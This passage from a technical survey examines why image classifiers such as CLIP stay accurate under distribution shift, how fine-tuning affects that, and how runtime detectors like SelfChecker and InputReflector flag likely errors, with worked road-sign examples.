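Here acc₁ is the accuracy of classifier f on the ordinary test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected from acc₁. Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 standard ImageNet classifiers. When each accuracy p is rescaled as log(p/(1 − p)) and acc₂ is plotted against acc₁, these classifiers lie close to a straight line.

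In their example, one classifier scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. Suppose β predicts shifted accuracies of 68% for the first and 79% for the second (both invented figures). The first then has an effective robustness of +7 percentage points and the second −3, although the second is more accurate on both test sets.

High effective robustness alone does not make a classifier useful. Networks trained to withstand tiny pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But the training lowered their accuracy so much that the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

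Training on more diverse data was the only approach Taori and colleagues tested that improved robustness to several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Some networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, but one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored −0.23.

CLIP models lose much less accuracy than ImageNet classifiers when the test images change. On ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test set, CLIP models lose only about 6 percentage points, while ImageNet classifiers typically lose 12. Across several natural shifts, CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones by up to 75%.

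Part of this improvement may come from how researchers measure it. Classifiers trained on ImageNet have an advantage on the ImageNet test set, because its images come from the same source as their training images, and they lose this advantage on any other test set. Zero-shot CLIP has no such advantage to lose, so its accuracy drops less. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that fitting a new final layer to ImageNet's labels raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted sets.

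### Varying the data, the captions and the loss

CLIP differs from earlier classifiers in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) changed one at a time to test which of them matters.

To test the effect of language, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network on these images with the text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two networks had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting training with CLIP's text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

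They then removed most of the language from a more varied collection, YFCC-15M, which has about 15 million captioned photographs. They trained a network on the photographs alone, then used a simple program to search the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. For 11.4% of the photographs, the program found exactly one such name, which they used as the photograph's label in a second round of training. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the whole collection, with its captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

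Neither changing the sentences that describe the classes nor training on ImageNet images with losses similar to CLIP's produced any real gain in robustness. Earlier experiments had shown that randomly removing images from a training set lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness the same. Fang and colleagues conclude that the mix of training images almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, by making it practical to train on a varied collection of images that nobody has labelled.

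This is good evidence that the source of the images matters more than their number or the language. It is weaker evidence about highly accurate classifiers, because the networks in these experiments got most ImageNet images wrong. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. The experiments also do not show why varied data helps. A varied collection may contain images like those in the test, or it may teach a network features that also work in conditions absent from the training data.

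### Removing the images most like the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tried to separate these two explanations. They used LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and several shifted test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. About 3.1% of the drawings had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of drawings with a duplicate in its training data, but only 35% of those with nothing similar.

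This suggests that CLIP does well partly because it has already seen similar drawings. To measure how much this matters, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed duplicates from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million images, and added the ImageNet training images. For each test drawing, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every web image that resembled the drawing more closely than that image did. This removed 8.3 million images. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the rest.

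When CLIP was retrained without the closest matches, its accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to get about 14%, so the retrained network's effective robustness, the gap between the two, was about 31 points. It had been about 36 points before, so the closest matches account for roughly 5 points. ImageNet classifiers usually have an advantage on ImageNet's own test set, but that cannot explain the remaining 31 points, because this CLIP had also trained on ImageNet's images.

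The result is less clear for real-world corner cases. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, deleting the closest matches lowered CLIP's accuracy only from 44.0% to 43.7%. Close matches therefore do not explain CLIP's accuracy there, but the model still misclassified more than half of the photographs.

The experiment also does not show how CLIP would handle a condition that is completely missing from its training data. It might remove the training images closest to a drawing of a dog but leave drawings of cats. CLIP could then combine what it learned from drawings of cats and photographs of dogs, much as it might recognise a cyclist in fog after seeing cars in fog. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether it does. Their group published another paper on visual style in 2024, and *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers as evidence that test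 sets defined by style overlap with LAION-400M.

Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Web data covers more conditions, and networks trained on it also do better on images without a close match in the training data.

### Rare conditions need far more images

Even in a collection of this size, some things appear millions of times and others only a few dozen times. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in five training collections. The concepts were mostly objects, along with some scenes and actions. A concept counted as present if both the caption and an automatic image tagger indicated it. For CLIP models, accuracy on a concept followed a log-linear relation:

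accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training images with the concept)

Each tenfold increase in the number of images adds about the same number of percentage points. This relation held for different network designs and collections, and also after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests.

Suppose the same relation applies to conditions such as fog or an unusual camera angle, and each tenfold increase in examples adds 10 points of accuracy. With 400 million randomly collected images, the figures might be as follows (the accuracies are invented).

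| Condition appears in | Training images | Accuracy | Random images needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 images | 400,000 | 80% | 400 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,000 | 60% | 40 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 40 | 40% | 4 trillion |

In the previous section's example, a million conditions each appear in 1 of every 10 million images and together make up 10% of use. In a collection of 400 million images, each condition would appear about 40 times, so the missing mass would be practically zero. But if a classifier were 40% accurate on these conditions, they would still add 6 percentage points to its overall error rate.

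The table also shows why deliberate collection is much more efficient. If developers could search for the rarest condition, they would need only 3,960 more images of it to reach the 4,000 in the middle row. However, Udandarao and colleagues compared different concepts and did not test how much adding images of one concept raises accuracy. They also did not measure light, weather or pose separately, so applying their result to these conditions is an extrapolation.

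Collecting data from more websites may not help much with rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues found that the same concepts tended to be rare in all the datasets they studied, even though the datasets' creators had used quite different methods.

### Fine-tuning for a narrow task

A car maker would probably not use CLIP as it is. According to OpenAI, zero-shot CLIP is weak at fine distinctions such as telling car models apart, and a sign classifier has to tell a speed limit of 50 from one of 80. Fine-tuning the network on labelled signs is the obvious remedy, but it can make the network less robust.

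If developers fine-tune CLIP on labelled signs photographed only by day, catastrophic forgetting may damage what it learned about night scenes, and they will not notice if they also test only by day. Fang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Andreassen and colleagues in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proposes a simple repair, known as WiSE-FT. Developers keep a copy of the original weights θ₀, fine-tune the network to get new weights θ₁, and then average the two:

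θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The mixing coefficient α lies between 0 and 1. The result is a single network of the original size, so it takes no longer to run.

The effect is easiest to see when only the last layer has changed, because averaging the weights then also averages the scores. In the invented example below, each number is the score of the correct label minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong label, so a positive number means the model chose the correct label.

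| Image | Original weights | Fine-tuned weights | Average, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign by day | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sign at night | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.15 |

The average gets both images right because, on each image, one network is right by more than the other is wrong. Any α between 0.2 and about 0.67 would work here. If the fine-tuned network had scored −0.9 at night, an equal average would have got that image wrong.

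When all the layers change, averaging the weights no longer averages the scores, and the mixture could be worse than either network. But *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* found that accuracy stays high along the whole line from the old weights to the new ones. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to text, describes the earlier work as improving accuracy under shift without lowering it on the fine-tuning task. Averaging can only restore robustness that the original network had, so if CLIP had never learned to read signs in snow, its old weights would be of little help.

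### Distortions that are rare even on the web

CLIP can do badly on kinds of images missing from its training data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it classified 88% of images correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. Even the small networks in the DeepXplore experiment, which had trained on such digits, did much better. OpenAI attributes the low score to CLIP generalising poorly to images unlike those it trained on.

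Web-scale training data already includes noise, blur and fog like those in ImageNet-C, because similar pictures are common on the internet. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a network has trained on those corruptions. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to avoid this problem, using six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, each at five strengths. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller photographs, and another brightens and darkens alternate squares in a chessboard pattern.

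They tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose multimodal models and 19 people. Each had to sort objects into 16 broad classes such as "bird" or "chair", so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The people saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to answer. The table gives the average over all six distortions and the results for three of them.

| | All six | Photo tiles | Glitches | Chessboard |
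|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model overall | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 53.1% |

The best model was well ahead of the best person on average, though people did better on the photo tiles and the glitches. Only a few years earlier, people had been far better than any network at recognising distorted images. This change is strong evidence that the networks have learned more than a list of familiar corruptions.

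The models still make errors on images people can read. Li and colleagues also measured error consistency, which is 1 if a model and a person fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts. The values ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45. Suppose the value is 0.3 for the best model, which was 67.5% accurate, and the average person, who was 47% accurate. The person would then be right and the model wrong on about 8% of all images, or one in six of the images the person got right, although a few of those would be lucky guesses.

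Some of the models' lead may also come from the background. One distortion covers the photograph with small patches, which at full strength hide more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that some models then guess the object from the background that is still visible. Guessing this way raises the score on LAION-C but could cause errors when a familiar object appears in an unusual place.

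Training on a missing condition helps even after web-scale training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based network on more than 336,000 distorted images. Its accuracy on one distortion, which redraws the photograph in short vertical lines, rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, so most of those images evidently contained enough information to be classified correctly. Its accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.6 points.

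GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of how well the best multimodal models of 2026 perform. Three more recent tests measure related skills, but not how often a current model misnames an object because its pose or the light has changed. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models can tell how far a photograph has been rotated, and people checked the doubtful images to make sure the rotation was visible. A model could fail this test and still name every object correctly. *RotBench* also cites a 2025 study by Pothiraj and colleagues, in which models became much less accurate at counting objects when some were partly hidden. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (2026) compares 15 models, including GPT-5.2, with people on small objects, which is relevant to distant road signs.

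### Small classifiers on devices

Many cameras and cars run classifiers much smaller than the models that score best on LAION-C. ResNet-50 got 19.9% of the distorted images right, and EfficientNet-B3, another fairly small network, got 33.2%. Both were trained only on ImageNet, so their low scores could be due to their size, their training data or both.

Comparing networks of the same family shows the effect of size more clearly. ConvNeXt-XXL, which was trained on LAION's images and captions, scored 54.8% on LAION-C, and the much smaller ConvNeXt-B scored 42.3%, though their later training also differed. Among smaller networks, training on web data did not always give a better result. A medium-sized vision transformer trained on LAION scored 36.4%, while one trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images scored 47.1%. The second network cut its images into smaller patches,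 which may have contributed to its higher score.

Encouragingly, Fang and colleagues report that in OpenAI's original tests, the size of a CLIP model did not affect its effective robustness. A small model would then be less accurate in general, but its accuracy would not drop more than expected under distribution shift. The classifier they trained on YFCC-15M also had an effective robustness close to CLIP's, though it used a small fraction of CLIP's 400 million training images.

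Developers could also train a small network to imitate a large, robust one, a technique called distillation. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that a fine-tuned CLIP model did significantly better when it also learned to imitate a WiSE-FT average. Because the imitating model was itself a CLIP model, the experiment does not show how robust a network small enough for a cheap camera could become.

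## Detecting corner cases while the classifier runs

Retraining can only fix failures that developers have found, so some researchers conclude that a system should also check for failures while it runs. They add a runtime detector, which estimates whether the classifier's prediction for the current image can be trusted. When the detector flags a prediction, the system can reject the label, replace it, or hand the decision to a person. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi and colleagues give the example of a car that checks its GPS data or alerts the driver when its classification of a road sign is uncertain.

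The detector doesn't have the correct label, so it needs other evidence that a prediction is wrong. A high softmax value doesn't guarantee that a prediction is correct, so many detectors use activations, the intermediate numbers that a network's layers compute between the pixels and the scores.

### A boundary around each class

In *Deep Validation*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed a detector of this kind for real-world corner cases. According to a summary on the blog AISecPaperShare, in *[dsn’19] Deep Validation*, developers can't specify which activations are legitimate, but images of different classes produce different patterns of activations, so the training images can show what is normal for each class.

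Deep Validation fits a one-class support vector machine to the activations of each class at each layer. This method draws a boundary around most of a set of points and needs no examples from outside the set. A new image has a signed distance from the boundary at each layer, which we can count as positive outside the boundary and negative inside. The detector adds up the distances over all L layers,

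D(x) = d₁(x) + d₂(x) + … + d_L(x)

and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. It presumably uses the boundaries of the class that the classifier chose, since the correct class is unknown.

Suppose a three-layer network misclassifies a 50 sign at dusk as an 80 sign. The image lies 0.6 outside the "80" boundary at the first layer, 0.3 outside at the second and 0.2 inside at the third. Distances inside a boundary count as negative, so the total is 0.7. A clear photograph of an 80 sign lies 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 inside the three boundaries, for a total of −1.2. With a threshold of 0, only the dusk image triggers an alarm. A detector that checked only the last layer would miss the error, because the dusk image is inside the boundary there.

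The number of boundaries grows quickly, from 30 for ten classes and three layers to 50,000 for 1,000 classes and 50 layers. *Deep One-Class Classification* also states that one-class support vector machines often fail on large datasets with many dimensions, and that developers typically need to choose suitable features first. Using a trained network's activations may reduce this problem because they are learned features. A detector may not need every layer. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fits a one-class classifier to the output of an early layer and reports substantially better results than the detectors it was compared with.

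### Distance to the nearest training images

A detector can also compare a new image with individual training images. Distance-based surprise adequacy, a measure that researchers devised for choosing test images, is the ratio

DSA(x) = a / b

Here, a is the distance between the activations of x and those of the nearest training image with the label the classifier gave x, and b is the distance from that training image to the nearest one of any other class. Dividing a by b adjusts for how close together the classes are.

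Suppose each image has two activations. A sign at dusk has the values (5, 1), and the classifier labels it "80". The nearest "80" training image is at (1, 4), a distance of 5. The distance from that training image to the nearest one of another class, at (1, 2), is 2. The ratio of the first distance to the second is 5/2 = 2.5. A sign at noon with the values (1, 4.5) is 0.5 from the same "80" image, so its ratio is 0.5/2 = 0.25. A threshold of 1 would flag the dusk sign and accept the noon sign.

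The ratio can miss an unfamiliar image if the classes are far apart. If b were 20 instead of 2, the dusk sign would also have a ratio of 0.25. Distances still seem a reasonable starting point. *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness* (2024), described earlier, compared four validators for test images, and those based on distance generally did better than those that estimated density or tried to reconstruct the image.

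### Comparing inner layers with the final answer

A network's hidden layers sometimes indicate the right label even though its final layer gives a wrong one. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues describe a network that labels a handwritten 6 as a 1 although most of its hidden layers indicate a different digit. Their program, SelfChecker, checks for such mismatches between the hidden layers and the final label.

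For each class and layer, SelfChecker uses kernel density estimation to estimate how densely the class's training images fill each region of the layer's activation space. This method places a small hump at each training image's activations and adds the humps together. For a new image, SelfChecker finds the class with the highest density at the image's activations in each layer. If that class differs from the classifier's answer in most layers, SelfChecker raises an alarm. It can also suggest another label.

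Suppose a classifier predicts "80", but three of the five layers SelfChecker checks indicate "50" and two indicate "80". SelfChecker then raises an alarm and might suggest "50" instead. Not every layer is useful, so SelfChecker tries different combinations on a validation set and keeps those that work best.

In the original tests on common image datasets, SelfChecker raised an alarm on 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. A later version, SelfChecker++, raised an alarm on 63.10% of wrong predictions and 5.77% of correct ones. After an alarm, SelfChecker++ uses a generative network to produce a similar image that looks more like the training data, and the classifier labels that image instead. Xiao and colleagues prefer an automatic correction because a person may not be available when an alarm occurs.

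### Borrowing a label from a similar image

SelfChecker assumes that images in use resemble its training and validation data, which is often untrue of corner cases. InputReflector, which Xiao, Lin and colleagues, in *Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection*, introduced, is meant for images that have shifted further. It trains an extra network to place normal images close together, moderately altered ones further away, and unrecognisable ones further still. It then measures the distance m from a new image to the nearest training image and applies two thresholds:

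- If m is below K_in, the image is normal, and the classifier labels it as usual.
- If m is between K_in and K_out, the image is "deviating", meaning altered but still recognisable.
- If m is above K_out, the image is out-of-distribution, and the system raises an alarm for a person to deal with.

For a deviating image, InputReflector uses a second extra network, trained to place images of the same class close together. It finds the training image whose output from this network is closest to the new image's output, and uses that training image's label. A blurry picture of a dress that the classifier labels as a pullover can thus get the label of a clear picture of a dress.

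Xiao and colleagues tested InputReflector on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10. They changed the images in six ways, including blur, brightness and rotation, and strengthened each change until the original classifier began to make mistakes. InputReflector recognised an average of 75.53% of these deviating images. They also report 30.78% higher accuracy than the original classifiers, whose accuracy on these images was low by design. This figure therefore doesn't show that InputReflector is better than ordinary data augmentation, which they compared it with separately.

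Catching more of the deviating images also means flagging more normal ones. With the threshold set to recognise 95% of deviating images, only 54.23% of normal images passed as normal, so InputReflector would replace the classifier's label on nearly half of the normal images. Many of the replacement labels might still be right, but a system that rejected flagged images instead would make no prediction for almost half of the normal ones.

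### An attempt to reproduce the results

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to reproduce the results of SelfChecker and another detector, DeepInfer, and compared both with a third program, Prophecy. They found the published software difficult to run, especially on new datasets and networks. SelfChecker's results on CIFAR-10 differed only slightly from the original figures. It caught 1,251 of the classifier's 1,955 mistakes on 10,000 images (63.99%) and raised false alarms on 239 of the 8,045 correct predictions (2.97%).

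SelfChecker was slow, however. It took about 22 minutes to check the 10,000 images on a server with 48 processor cores. That is about seven images a second, while many cameras record thirty. It also used more than seven gigabytes of memory, which would be hard to provide in a small device.

Prophecy learns rules for separating right from wrong predictions from the classifier's activations on both. On CIFAR-10 it caught only 4.89% of the errors. Pinconschi and colleagues think this was because the classifier made few mistakes on its training images, so Prophecy had few errors to learn from. When they balanced the examples, it caught 73.96% of errors but raised false alarms on 17.88% of correct predictions.

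They concluded that DeepInfer did best on average, but their published counts cast doubt on this. For CIFAR-10, the counts imply 4,401 wrong predictions, although the classifier made only 1,955. They also credit DeepInfer with 8,045 correct verdicts, exactly the number of images the classifier labelled correctly. The same match occurs in every other test of DeepInfer in the study. The counts may therefore measure the classifier's accuracy rather than how well DeepInfer detects errors.

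### Most alarms can be false

A detector with a high detection rate can still raise mostly false alarms if the classifier rarely fails. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of images wrong, and a detector catches 90% of the errors but raises an alarm on 5% of correct predictions. Out of 10,000 images, the classifier gets 100 wrong and 9,900 right. The detector raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

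In general, if p is the classifier's error rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table compares this example with SelfChecker's results in the replication.

| Classifier's error rate | Errors detected | False alarms on correct predictions | Alarms per 10,000 images | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.55% (SelfChecker on CIFAR-10) | 63.99% | 2.97% | 1,490 | 84% |
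| 1%, with SelfChecker's rates | 63.99% | 2.97% | 358 | 18% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 509 | 2% |

In the replication, 84% of SelfChecker's alarms flagged actual errors, largely because the classifier was wrong on nearly one image in five. If the classifier were wrong on 1% of images and SelfChecker's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only 18% of its alarms would flag actual errors. Those rates may change, because the few errors of a very accurate classifier could be harder or easier to detect.

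In a car that passes 200 signs a day, the detector in the third row would catch about nine errors and raise about fifty false alarms over five days. To make half of its alarms real without catching fewer errors, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

An alarm is more likely to mark a real error when a condition causes many errors. The invented classifier from the first section gets 40% of night images wrong. If the detector still caught 90% of errors and raised false alarms on 5% of correct predictions, about 92% of its alarms at night would mark real errors. But those rates may not hold at night if developers measured them on daytime images.

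### The detector has a coverage problem too

Developers fit detectors, like classifiers, to limited data. Deep Validation's boundaries, SelfChecker's densities and InputReflector's thresholds all depend on the training images. If all of those images were taken in the daytime, the detector has no information about which night images the classifier can handle. Pinconschi and colleagues say that monitors of this kind apply mainly to new images that follow the training distribution. InputReflector's tests, in which SelfChecker did badly on deviating images, support this.

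A detector that rejects every unfamiliar image can also discard many correct labels. If the invented classifier receives 10,000 images in use and 3,000 of them were taken at night, rejecting those 3,000 would prevent 1,200 errors but discard 1,800 correct labels. The car could no longer read signs after dark. The other 7,000 images would still include 70 errors, because daytime accuracy would remain 99%.

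Recognising that something is unfamiliar may be easier than naming it. Someone who can't read Thai can still tell at a glance that a sign isn't in English. Zoppi and colleagues note that what makes unfamiliar data hard to classify also makes it detectable, as long as developers can describe the normal data precisely.

Tests of InputReflector offer some evidence for the reply. Xiao, Lin and colleagues trained it with blur as the only change, but it also detected changes in brightness, contrast, zoom, rotation and shear. Averaged over all six changes, it rated a randomly chosen deviating image as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one about 87% of the time, compared with about 71% for an earlier method, G-ODIN. The tests used small images and computer-generated changes, so it is unclear how well the result applies to real roads.

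However, a detector of unfamiliar images cannot catch errors on images that look familiar, such as a foggy sign that a classifier trained on fog still misclassifies. It can also mistake an unrecognisable image for a familiar one. Xiao, Lin and colleagues found that a picture of trousers with altered contrast could resemble a handwritten 1.

Another approach compares the classifier with itself instead of with its training images. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) measures how much the softmax values change when the image is transformed, on the assumption that a reliable prediction should stay much the same. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

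KL = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the softmax values for the original image and q₁, q₂ and so on are those for the transformed one. Suppose a classifier gives "80" a value of 0.7 and "50" a value of 0.3. If slightly brightening the image changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02. If it changes them to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.58, and the detector would probably raise an alarm.

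A detector that transforms the image and checks whether the classifier's label changes would suit the many errors that appear at one brightness or angle and disappear at the next. It would miss a sign at dusk that the classifier mislabels "80" at every brightness the detector tries. The transformation must also preserve the correct label, so the detector should not mirror a sign with an arrow that points left.

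Simpler detectors, such as those that reject predictions with low softmax values, might catch more corner cases with the newer networks that Hekler and colleagues tested than with older ones, because the newer networks' confidence better matched their accuracy on altered images. These detectors would still miss confident errors.

### What a rejection costs

Detectors can make a system look more accurate by rejecting difficult images. The abstract of DISSECTOR (ICSE 2020), a detector, reports that accuracy in use rose by up to 20% on ImageNet. Developers judging such a result also need to know how many images the system rejected and how many of those it had classified correctly.

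Zoppi and colleagues propose measures for this. They call a classifier combined with a detector a fail-controlled classifier, because it is meant to turn wrong answers into missing ones, which the rest of the system can handle more easily. If ε is the original error rate, the detector rejects a share φ_m of all images that were errors and a share φ_c that were correct. The errors that remain are

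ε_w = ε − φ_m

In the example with 1% errors, φ_m is 0.9% and φ_c is 4.95%. The error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the system gives no label for 5.85% of images.

Their experiments show how much this trade-off varies. On records of computer network traffic, one detector cut errors from 12.33% to 2.25% but rejected 24.45% of the inputs, fewer than half of which had been misclassified. On data from a control system, another detector cut errors from 12.57% to 0.13%, and over 99% of the inputs it rejected had been misclassified. Neither test used images, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a sign classifier might achieve.

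The choice of threshold also matters. Rejecting predictions with a probability below 0.8 removed 62.12% of the predictions from one network traffic classifier, but almost none from other classifiers.

Whether to reject a label depends on what the system can do without it. If a share q of alarms is real, a rejection is worthwhile when

q × (cost of a wrong label) > cost of a rejection

Suppose q is 15% and a wrong label causes a loss of 100 units. Acting on the label after an alarm causes an average loss of 15 units. If the car can look up the speed limit on a map, rejecting the label might cause a loss of only 1 unit, so the car should reject it. If its only alternative is to brake hard in traffic, rejecting the label might cause a loss of 30 units, so the car should act on the label.

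On a railway, when a component stops responding, the system can enter a safe state by stopping the train. Zoppi and colleagues point out that aircraft systems don't have this option, so they have to tolerate the missing answer and keep running. If the software rejects the label from the only camera that can see an obstacle, the danger remains and the software still has to choose a course, with less information.

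Handing over to a person works only if the person has enough time to react. If a driver needs five seconds to look up and take control, a car travelling at 100 km/h will cover about 140 metres in that time and may already have passed the sign that caused the alarm.
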